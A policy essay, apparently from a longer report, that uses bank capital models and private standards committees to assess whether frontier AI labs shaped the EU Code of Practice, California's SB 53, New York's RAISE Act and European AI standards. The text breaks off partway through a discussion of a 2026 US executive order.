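*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to examine what happened in Germany. German banks moved their lending to the new approach in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the banks' models with loans still under fixed charges. In their 2016 working paper, they report that the estimates banks used for regulation were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the example above, an error of half a point would save the bank a quarter of its capital.

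Three other findings make it less likely that default rates exceeded the estimates just because the economy did worse than expected. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, even though the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. And banks that had more to gain from understating the risk understated it more.

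Large banks' capital requirements fell and they lent more, at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted the models. The large banks gained this advantage by lowering their own costs, without anyone raising the smaller banks' costs. Any bank could legally adopt a model, but it was worthwhile only for those with enough loans, data and specialists to build one and get it approved.

The study is much better evidence of who gained from the rule than of how it came about. Banks asked for their models to count in setting capital requirements, but supervisors had a good reason of their own to agree, because a flat charge requires the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one. The German results therefore support only part of a finding of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test.

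Behn, Haselmann and Vig do show that the rule failed at its stated purpose. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they conclude that overall credit risk at financial institutions increased. They criticise Basel III, the revision that followed the 2008 financial crisis, for keeping the models and adding complexity, and they favour simpler and more transparent rules. The Basel Committee later moved partly in that direction. In 2017, 21 years after it first accepted banks' own models, it agreed to phase in a floor, so that a bank using models must eventually hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the fixed charges would require.

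### Volvo's seat belt

A company's practice can also become law without excluding its competitors. In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free. Regulators in the United States and many other countries later required belts of this type, which have saved many lives.

Other carmakers still had to pay for the belts and the anchor points, and Volvo had a head start. But they didn't have to pay Volvo or rely on its judgement, and anyone with a crash-test rig could check whether the belt worked. Volvo was also a fairly small manufacturer, so its case is weaker evidence of what a dominant company would do.

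### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions could explain why the other three cases went wrong: a private committee made the decision, governments gave the result legal force, there was a rival method that the rule could exclude or disfavour, and few outsiders knew enough to object. Some of the cases fit these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Plastic conduit | Boiler cutoffs | Bank models |
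|---|---|---|---|
| Private committee | Yes | Yes | No, public officials |
| Adoption into law | Yes, in most states | Yes, in 46 states | Yes |
| Rival method | Plastic tubing | Cutoff with a time delay | Fixed charges |
| Few outside experts | No, a panel had approved the product | Doubtful, since Hardin did not ask the other members | Yes, each bank knew its own loans best |

Of these factors, only legal force and a rival method are present in all three cases. Ignorance had little to do with the plastic-conduit vote, in which the steel companies outvoted people who understood the product. In all three cases, a company with money at stake could also determine the answer, or most of it, before anyone without a stake had checked it.

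These cases also can't show how often standards go wrong, because nobody sues over a standard that works. In a joint brief, the United States and the Federal Trade Commission counted 32,000 private standards in the country, from more than 420 organisations, and noted that standards can help competition as well as block it. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends the participation of experts who have an interest in the outcome, as long as the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. James could sit on the boiler subcommittee while holding a position at McDonnell & Miller, but he misused the seat by acting against a competitor without telling anyone.

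For AI, the condition about private committees is met in Europe, where private organisations draft the harmonised standards for the AI Act, though that doesn't mean labs have enough seats to control the drafting. It isn't met when a legislature writes the statute itself. When a law requires each lab to follow its own frontier safety framework, no committee is involved, and the lab sets its own terms much as a bank did with its model.

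Standards are clearly being adopted into law, but less automatically than with the electrical code. The European Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard, which gives a public authority a chance to catch a biased text if its staff can recognise one.

Rival methods of overseeing AI exist too, but they are harder to identify than Carlon's plastic tubing, which was a finished product whose lost sales gave the company a reason to sue. If a standard leaves out a promising way of monitoring a model, there may be no company whose business depends on that method, and so no one with a reason to complain. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most likely exception. They cannot watch what every user does, so a rule requiring such monitoring would suit labs that run their models on their own servers and exclude almost anyone who releases a model's weights.

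Academics and government institutes can judge whether a test is well designed, but only the lab knows how an unreleased model performed on it, unless it gives outsiders access. In this respect, AI most resembles banking. A lab that tests its own model under its framework saves money when it finds low risk, because it can skip the extra precautions. German banks with a similar incentive understated their risks, and economists could detect this because borrowers default every year and those defaults can be compared with the banks' estimates. The disasters that labs test for are rare or have never happened, so a lab could understate a model's dangers for years before any event proved it wrong.

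## How much of existing AI law copies the labs' safety frameworks?

Three legal texts now call for a frontier safety framework: the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic published its own framework almost two years before the earliest of them. All three adopt the labs' basic idea, and the EU chapter also copies much of the detail. Public officials' main additions were rules on reporting accidents to the government and protecting whistleblowers.

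### Where the frameworks came from

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals them can run the model.)

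Two months later Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be. Claude 2, Anthropic's current model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. For each level, the policy listed the security Anthropic needed before storing such a model and the safeguards it needed before release. If a model reached a level before these were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release.

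Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, to avoid crossing a level unnoticed. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same performance without better training techniques. Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning, so that a model's effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became as dangerous as the level described.

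Anthropic based its framework partly on other people's work. It modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for handling dangerous biological materials. It credited the general design to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, and mentioned government proposals from the UK, the EU and the US. Its measures for level 2 overlapped substantially with the White House commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same autumn, welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

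OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. They differ from Anthropic's policy in many details but take the same approach: choose some dangerous capabilities, set levels in advance, test for them, and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

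*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) classes all of these as self-governance. But governments had been asking for frameworks for more than a year before any legislature required one. By 2025, officials had already encouraged and partly shaped the lab frameworks that legislators could copy.

### The texts side by side

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only the providers of the most advanced models, a group the Commission describes as small. Signing the code is optional. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its heaviest duties only on large frontier developers. The law's full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

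New York's law changed a lot after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The governor negotiated amendments before signing the law that December, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats long passages of SB 53 word for word.

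| Duty | Anthropic's policy (2023) | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Who had it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Safety levels, each defined before a model reaches the one below | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Describe the thresholds used | As SB 53, but "in detail" | Labs, with ARC Evals |
| Evaluation before release | Yes, and during training | Yes, as part of a full risk assessment | Describe how assessments enter the decision to release | As SB 53 | Labs, in the White House commitments |
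| Mitigations | Safeguards for each level, or a pause | Go ahead only if risks are acceptable | Describe how test results lead to mitigations | As SB 53 | Labs |
| Weight security | Measures against thieves, stricter at level 3 | Measures to meet a stated security goal | Describe the practices used | As SB 53 | Labs, in the White House commitments |
| Published reports | Model cards, and test results where possible | Full report to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Public report with each new model | As SB 53 | Labs |
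| Incident reporting | To other labs, and to authorities in the worst misuse cases | To the regulator, within 2 to 15 days | To the state, within 15 days | To the state, within 72 hours | Officials, as a duty with a deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Anonymous reporting inside the company | Non-retaliation, as one sign of a healthy risk culture | Legal protection, enforceable in court | None | Legislators |

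Most entries in the SB 53 column begin with "describe". The Act requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the first four in the table. New York changed "approaches" to "handles" and asked for detail. Neither state chose a threshold, a test or a safeguard, so each lab decides what to publish on each required subject.

The states set one threshold that can be compared with Anthropic's, and they didn't copy it. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. In 2023 Anthropic used the term for risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A legislature that was simply following Anthropic would be unlikely to set the financial threshold more than a hundred times lower.

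The EU Code is much closer to the labs' documents. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same unusual feature, a promise to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. Signatories also run quick tests at set points in training, which they may define by time or computing power, as Anthropic did. They add a safety margin, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's sixfold buffer. The Code also uses the terms "model specification", which is close to OpenAI's name for its document on how its models should behave, and "helpful-only", the labs' term for a version of a model that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests.

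Some of the security detail that Anthropic's framework shares with the Code may come from RAND, an American research institute, rather than from the labs. When Anthropic wrote its level 3 security measures, it consulted the people writing a RAND report on securing model weights. The Code's drafters cite a RAND report on the same subject as guidance.

In several places the drafters asked for more than Anthropic had promised. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with a detailed justification for going ahead. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months. After release, the signatory must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

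Signatories must also assess the risk of large-scale manipulation. Here the Code departs from OpenAI's framework, which tracked persuasion in 2023 but dropped that category in April 2025, three months before the Code came out.

### What legislators added

In 2023 Anthropic promised to discuss incidents with other labs once it had level 3 models, and to work with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases of misuse. It set no deadline for reporting incidents to a government. California gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York shortened the 15 days to 72 hours. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares this procedure to cybersecurity breach reporting, which suggests that legislators had a model for it outside the AI industry.

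California defines an incident narrowly. A lab whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft to the state only if it leads to death or injury. If the lab has signed the EU Code, it has to tell the AI Office within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

SB 53 also adds requirements for models that a lab uses internally. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues warned that such use appeared to be ungoverned, and they recommended that labs extend their frameworks to cover it. Anthropic had partly done so in 2023, when it promised to log and monitor its own use of level 3 models. SB 53 requires every large developer to cover internal use in its framework and, by default, to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from that use every three months.

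Anthropic had promised a way for staff to report breaches of its policy anonymously within the company. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Only the state can shift the burden of proof in this way.

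New York's RAISE Act originally added more, but amendments removed much of it. The June 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amended act has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster titled its article on the changes *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

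New York kept some additions to California's scheme. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs, and the office can make further reporting rules. But overall, the amendments brought the act closer to what labs already did. The text doesn't show who asked for those changes.

### Why codify what labs already do?

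Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, writing that the bill "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. The statement plainly admits that the law generally follows the labs, though it slightly overstates the match, since Anthropic's policy did not already include a deadline for reporting incidents to the state.

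The legislators were just as open about drawing on the labs' practices. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use of frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. New York's legislators repeated the passage almost unchanged. SB 53 also lets a developer publish the required information in a system card or model card, which labs already release with new models.

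One phrase in SB 53 may have come from Anthropic. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and in its 2023 statement Anthropic called its policy "a series of technical and organizational protocols". The similarity is suggestive, but "technical and organisational measures" is a stock phrase in European data-protection law, so a drafter could have arrived at the wording independently.

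Anthropic argued for the bill by saying that, without a law, labs with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. In a later post, it added that the law would prevent labs from "quietly" dropping these commitments when their models improved or their rivals caught up. A careful lab that feared being undercut could make this argument sincerely.

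Some people outside the labs also wanted a law of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked a working group to recommend an approach to AI governance, and Anthropic says the group endorsed the principle of "trust but verify". The legislators credited the group with "sound principles" in the law's findings, and named whistleblower protection and incident reporting among the tools they valued. They went furthest beyond lab practice on those two subjects.

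The panel had some ties to the industry. Anthropic describes the panel's members as academics and industry experts. One of its three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, according to a notice on the company's website. The appointment came after the panel had finished and is not evidence of how he worked on it, but anyone who doubts the panel's independence will cite it.

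The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, none of which is a lab. It dates the Assembly amendments containing the framework duty to 5 September, three days before Anthropic endorsed the bill, so the endorsement can't have produced them. However, a company may well talk to a legislator long before it endorses a bill.

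Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture based on the texts. Everybody concedes that the law matches the labs' frameworks, but capture also requires a shift away from the public interest, and the panel's support is some evidence that the law served that interest. A critic would have to argue that California could have had a better law. Anthropic did prefer SB 53 to SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, because SB 53 relied on disclosure and avoided "prescriptive technical mandates".

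### What legislators could have written without the labs

Lawmakers could have written most of these provisions without the labs' frameworks. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for other dangerous products, including biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, experimental aircraft and drugs. Recurring themes included risk evaluation, restrictions and oversight, disclosure of safety information and limits on access inside an organisation. A lawmaker who had read only those rules would probably have arrived at testing, mitigation, secure storage and reporting, and might also have required a regulator's approval before release, as for a new drug. None of the three AI texts requires such approval.

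A legislature could also have set a numerical limit on risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares British government guidance with Anthropic's policy, suggests that companies tie their levels to probabilities. For example, a company might place a model at level 4 if, before safeguards, its yearly probability of causing the harm in question is above 0.01%. Level 3 would begin at 0.0001%.

A statute could impose the same probability limit on every lab, but someone would have to estimate the probability for each model. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was not yet possible to put a true upper bound on what a model can do. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether a model exceeded the limit, and a court would have little basis for deciding between them.

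New York's abandoned ban on unreasonable risk is simpler. If a court rather than the developer judged what was unreasonable, the ban could work without any safety framework, much as negligence law works without a list of every careless act. But a lab might not learn what the rule required until it was sued.

Capability thresholds would have been the hardest part to write without the labs. Writing them means deciding what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous, then finding a way to test for it. In 2023, labs and the few outsiders with access to their models had much of the relevant experience. California and New York copied the idea of a framework but avoided this problem by letting each developer set its own thresholds, so they still depend on the labs for what the frameworks contain.

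That dependence extends to what counts as good practice. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The EU Code defines a best practice as one "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as the best way to deal with the risk. A costly precaution might therefore stop counting as best practice if every lab gave it up. The EU Code partly guards against this by requiring many measures to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. It also allows alternative methods. SB 53 has no standard above best practice.

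### What a lab owes to its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Suppose a lab's framework says it won't release a model that can plan an attack on a power grid until outside testers have approved the safeguards. If a new model turns out to have this ability and the lab then releases it without their approval, the lab has broken the law, even though the legislature never required outside approval.

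Suppose the lab removes the testers from its framework in March. It has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't give the state power to reject the justification, so the April release doesn't breach the framework. On the Act's wording, the lab might release the model before the public learns of the change, because the 30 days run from the modification. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter. It required the board to approve any change, and Anthropic promised to publish the change before acting on it.

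A lab therefore violates the duty if it ignores its promises, but the duty does little to stop it from withdrawing them publicly. Making the change public still has some value, because journalists, customers and employees can compare the two versions and ask why the testers are gone. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, so a lab can't advertise precautions it doesn't take.

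The same duty gives a lab a reason to promise less. Committing to "appropriate testing", which is very hard to violate, is safer than committing to "at least 40 hours of expert testing", which a lab could easily violate by accident. A $1 million fine is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the Act's threshold for a large developer. But the lab would want to avoid a lawsuit from the attorney general whatever the fine, and its lawyers will have reviewed the draft framework with that risk in mind.

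The Code of Practice places stricter requirements on its signatories. Their frameworks must be state of the art, and they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version within five business days of its approval. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to a regulator.

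### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how it would comply with SB 53. It was the first major AI company to explain this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that much of the framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. But its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay separate as "our voluntary safety policy", which could go beyond the law or differ from it.

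Two months later, with version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in the voluntary document, which was not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, and the May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still opened with the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

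Less than six months after warning that competition might lead labs to cut back their safety programmes, Anthropic weakened its own policy for a competitive reason. SB 53, in force since 1 January, did not prevent this because it contains no duty to pause and Anthropic had designated a different document as its compliance framework. Even if the pledge had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and its reasons for the change.

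Anthropic abandoned the pledge openly by publishing the new policy, which also contains other kinds of commitments. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because the law would stop labs from dropping commitments quietly. The law does make that harder for any commitment in the document it covers, but it doesn't stop a lab from dropping one openly.

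Companies have a decent reason to keep two documents. If every aspiration in a voluntary policy could lead to a lawsuit, a prudent company would delete the ambitious ones, and the public would no longer see what the company thinks it should do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, instead cites the two documents as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if it has to. He doubts that legislators can specify a risk report that a determined lab couldn't game.

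The separation may also be incomplete, despite Anthropic's separate labels. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that definition too. An attorney general could try to hold Anthropic to both documents. The law also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so Anthropic could not legally make a false claim to be following its voluntary policy.

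Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code has no exception for a signatory that is falling behind a competitor. On this point the Code, which borrowed heavily from the labs' frameworks in 2025, is now stricter than Anthropic's framework, which was the first of them.

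## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

In Europe, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes the technical standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three private organisations that can write harmonised standards, set it up in June 2021, three years before the Act became law. Its standards are for high-risk systems, such as AI used in schools, workplaces and courts. The general-purpose models that frontier labs make come under the Code of Practice, which is drafted separately. In the United States, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the labs.

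### From a request to a legal standard

The European Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023 and replaced it with an amended one in 2025, after the Act had passed. The Commission left out ETSI, the third organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, reported in *Bias baked in* (January 2025) that this was because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand at ETSI.

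A company can take part in JTC 21 only through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. It joins the body, pays a membership fee and asks to take part. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that settles the country's position, and a delegation presents that position at JTC 21's plenary meetings. Experts write the drafts in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers rather than for a country. When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national body during a public enquiry. The national bodies then hold a formal vote.

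A finished standard gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it. Before that, officials check it against criteria that the Commission described in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. For example, the standard's tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company selling it. The second criterion could protect new entrants, because a clause requiring every developer to have a testing department should fail it. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after the standard is cited.

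As of that reply, the Commission had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. Work on the standards was late, and the Commission was considering guidance to fill the gap.

Most participants see the text only after someone else has written it. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said the writing often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. He said companies offer their internal policies, since a standard close to a company's own policy is easier for it to follow, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame."

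Shrishak, who has seen the process from inside, describes what Dickinson accused the technology companies of. But he doesn't identify a clause that began as a company's policy, and the public can't look for one because the working documents are confidential.

### Who is on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other participants had clearly described as involved, plus a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. They found 143 people in total.

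| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 78 people, or 55% of the total. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the consultants with industry because they don't have to declare who pays them, and some of its sources suspected that large companies hired consultants to represent them in countries where the companies had no office.

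The list is incomplete, as Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged. The Commission, which has access to the full register, put the number of experts at more than 200 in January 2025. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants may be more likely to report theirs because advertising this kind of work can win them clients.

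The European Commission has given two different answers about the balance between industry and other experts. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still had the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, run by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

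Both could be true of the same committee. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents, 89 of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list (62%) would fall outside industry. The questionnaire's results are on an online platform closed to the public, so outsiders can't check how it classified consultants or how many people answered.

The more serious limit is that most of the companies on the list don't train frontier models. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, in fields such as medical devices and telecoms. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It named nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The count is therefore evidence that large technology companies have access to the committee, but only weak evidence about frontier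 labs.

A count of seats also can't show who changed the text. One person who writes drafts may have more influence than ten who attend meetings, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. An expert with long experience in AI standardisation recalled hearing people from seven countries express very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen colleagues from one company support each other from different delegations.

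The national committees, which send the voting delegations, have few members from civil society. Civil society members made up 4% of France's AI committee and two of the 89 members of the UK's. Microsoft officers regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, so the role doesn't let Microsoft decide how those countries vote, though it probably gives the officers more weight in the discussions beforehand.

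Industry doesn't hold all the important positions, however. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. If chairs influence a group's consensus as much as Corporate Europe Observatory believes, small firms have considerable influence over some of the central standards.

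### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 bases some of its standards on international ones. Under long-standing agreements, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that meet European requirements. For AI, these come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. According to JTC 21's own progress chart, more than a third of the standards it was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to international ones.

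Civil-society groups find it harder to take part at the international level. The four organisations that the EU pays to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have no automatic right to join SC 42, and Dornier said that taking part would require them to double their resources. A Huawei vice president chairs SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia lead some of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory found an editor listed for seven of the international standards that JTC 21 was drawing on. Six of the editors were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

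ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee edited it at SC 42 and also edited the corresponding item at JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard under the AI Act.

Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 was the wrong kind of standard because it covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. In the Act, "risk" also means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in the international standard it means risk to the organisation. One expert feared that companies could use the standard's definition to weigh harm to people's rights against profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and change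 whatever didn't fit European law. The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for this part of the Act because of the standard's concept of risk and overall objective.

This is the best-documented attempt to bring a text that industry had edited into European AI law, and it failed. An anonymous committee member described who pushed for it, but the Commission's finding that the text was unsuitable is on the record. In this case, officials recognised the problem early enough to stop the standard. The dispute still caused delay, which hurts small companies most if they are relying on a standard to learn how to comply. Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but offered no evidence of intent.

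Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, said that many stakeholders preferred standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. The expert on both committees said that technology companies in SC 42 often lobbied successfully to keep provisions as recommendations, because requirements cost money. These companies seem to have wanted weak rules for everybody, whereas companies trying to burden their rivals would normally want strict requirements that they already met themselves. Carpenter and Moss would call pushing for weak rules corrosive capture if the other parts of their test were met.

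### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry that September (1974/2025/MIK). In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their employers.

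Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice prompted some of Anjinho's questions. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public therefore has an overriding interest in access to them. But the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the rulings.

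In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had "several key responsibilities". Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. The observers explain the law to the experts but don't draft the standards. About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the drafts fitted together.

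The Commission was much less willing to open the committee to the public. It argued that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It could not supply official figures on who the members represent. The online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so the officials who will approve the standards can't use it to see who employs the people writing them.

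CEN and CENELEC answered that they had done more to inform the public about AI standards than about other standards. They pointed to a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group, and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Hallensleben also published the progress chart that Corporate Europe Observatory used, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee. None of these sources lists the members' employers or shows who proposed a clause.

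In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the standards work but found that important transparency issues remained. She asked for a meeting by mid-June on whether the Commission has the legal power to make the standards bodies more open. The case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), still listed the inquiry as ongoing in June 2026, and she has not yet decided whether there was maladministration by the Commission.

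### Who had access to the Code's drafters?

The labs have more at stake in the Code of Practice, because it applies to their own models. The EU's AI Office invited providers of general-purpose models and national authorities to take part in the drafting, and gave other groups a supporting role. The independent chairs of the drafting process included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and various academics. The process attracted 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest.

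Only the providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. A private meeting lets a company explain an objection, answer follow-up questions and learn which arguments persuade the drafters, which is hard to do in a written submission. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from this that the providers would do the bulk of the work. That goes further than its evidence, because meeting the drafters doesn't mean a company writes the text.

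There is also a legitimate reason for separate meetings. Only the providers could tell the chairs whether, for example, a test was practical to run during training, and a company is unlikely to discuss unreleased models in front of its competitors' customers. This would justify private sessions on technical subjects, but not leaving civil society and small developers without equivalent time to respond to what the labs said there.

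*Bias baked in* shows that access was unequal during the early drafting, but it does not trace any change in the text to a lab. It was published two months after the first draft and six months before the final version, so it could not have traced changes in the finished Code to labs.

The finished Code goes beyond the labs' frameworks in places, but it borrows heavily from them, so the labs' practices clearly influenced the drafters. Whether the workshops influenced them is less clear, because the drafters could have read all the frameworks online.

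### The American executive order

The most important American standards for frontier models may not be public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a category of "covered frontier models", which the government can examine before release if the developer agrees.

Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* relays a claim from the news site TechTimes that five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI) were co-designing the thresholds for this category. The article adds that the labs were designing a system their own models had already cleared. If true, this would be a very direct case of incumbents writing their own standard.

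The text of the order doesn't support the claim. It divides the work into two parts:

- Officials develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination in consultation with other officials. The order gives developers no role in it, though officials may share their assessments with them.
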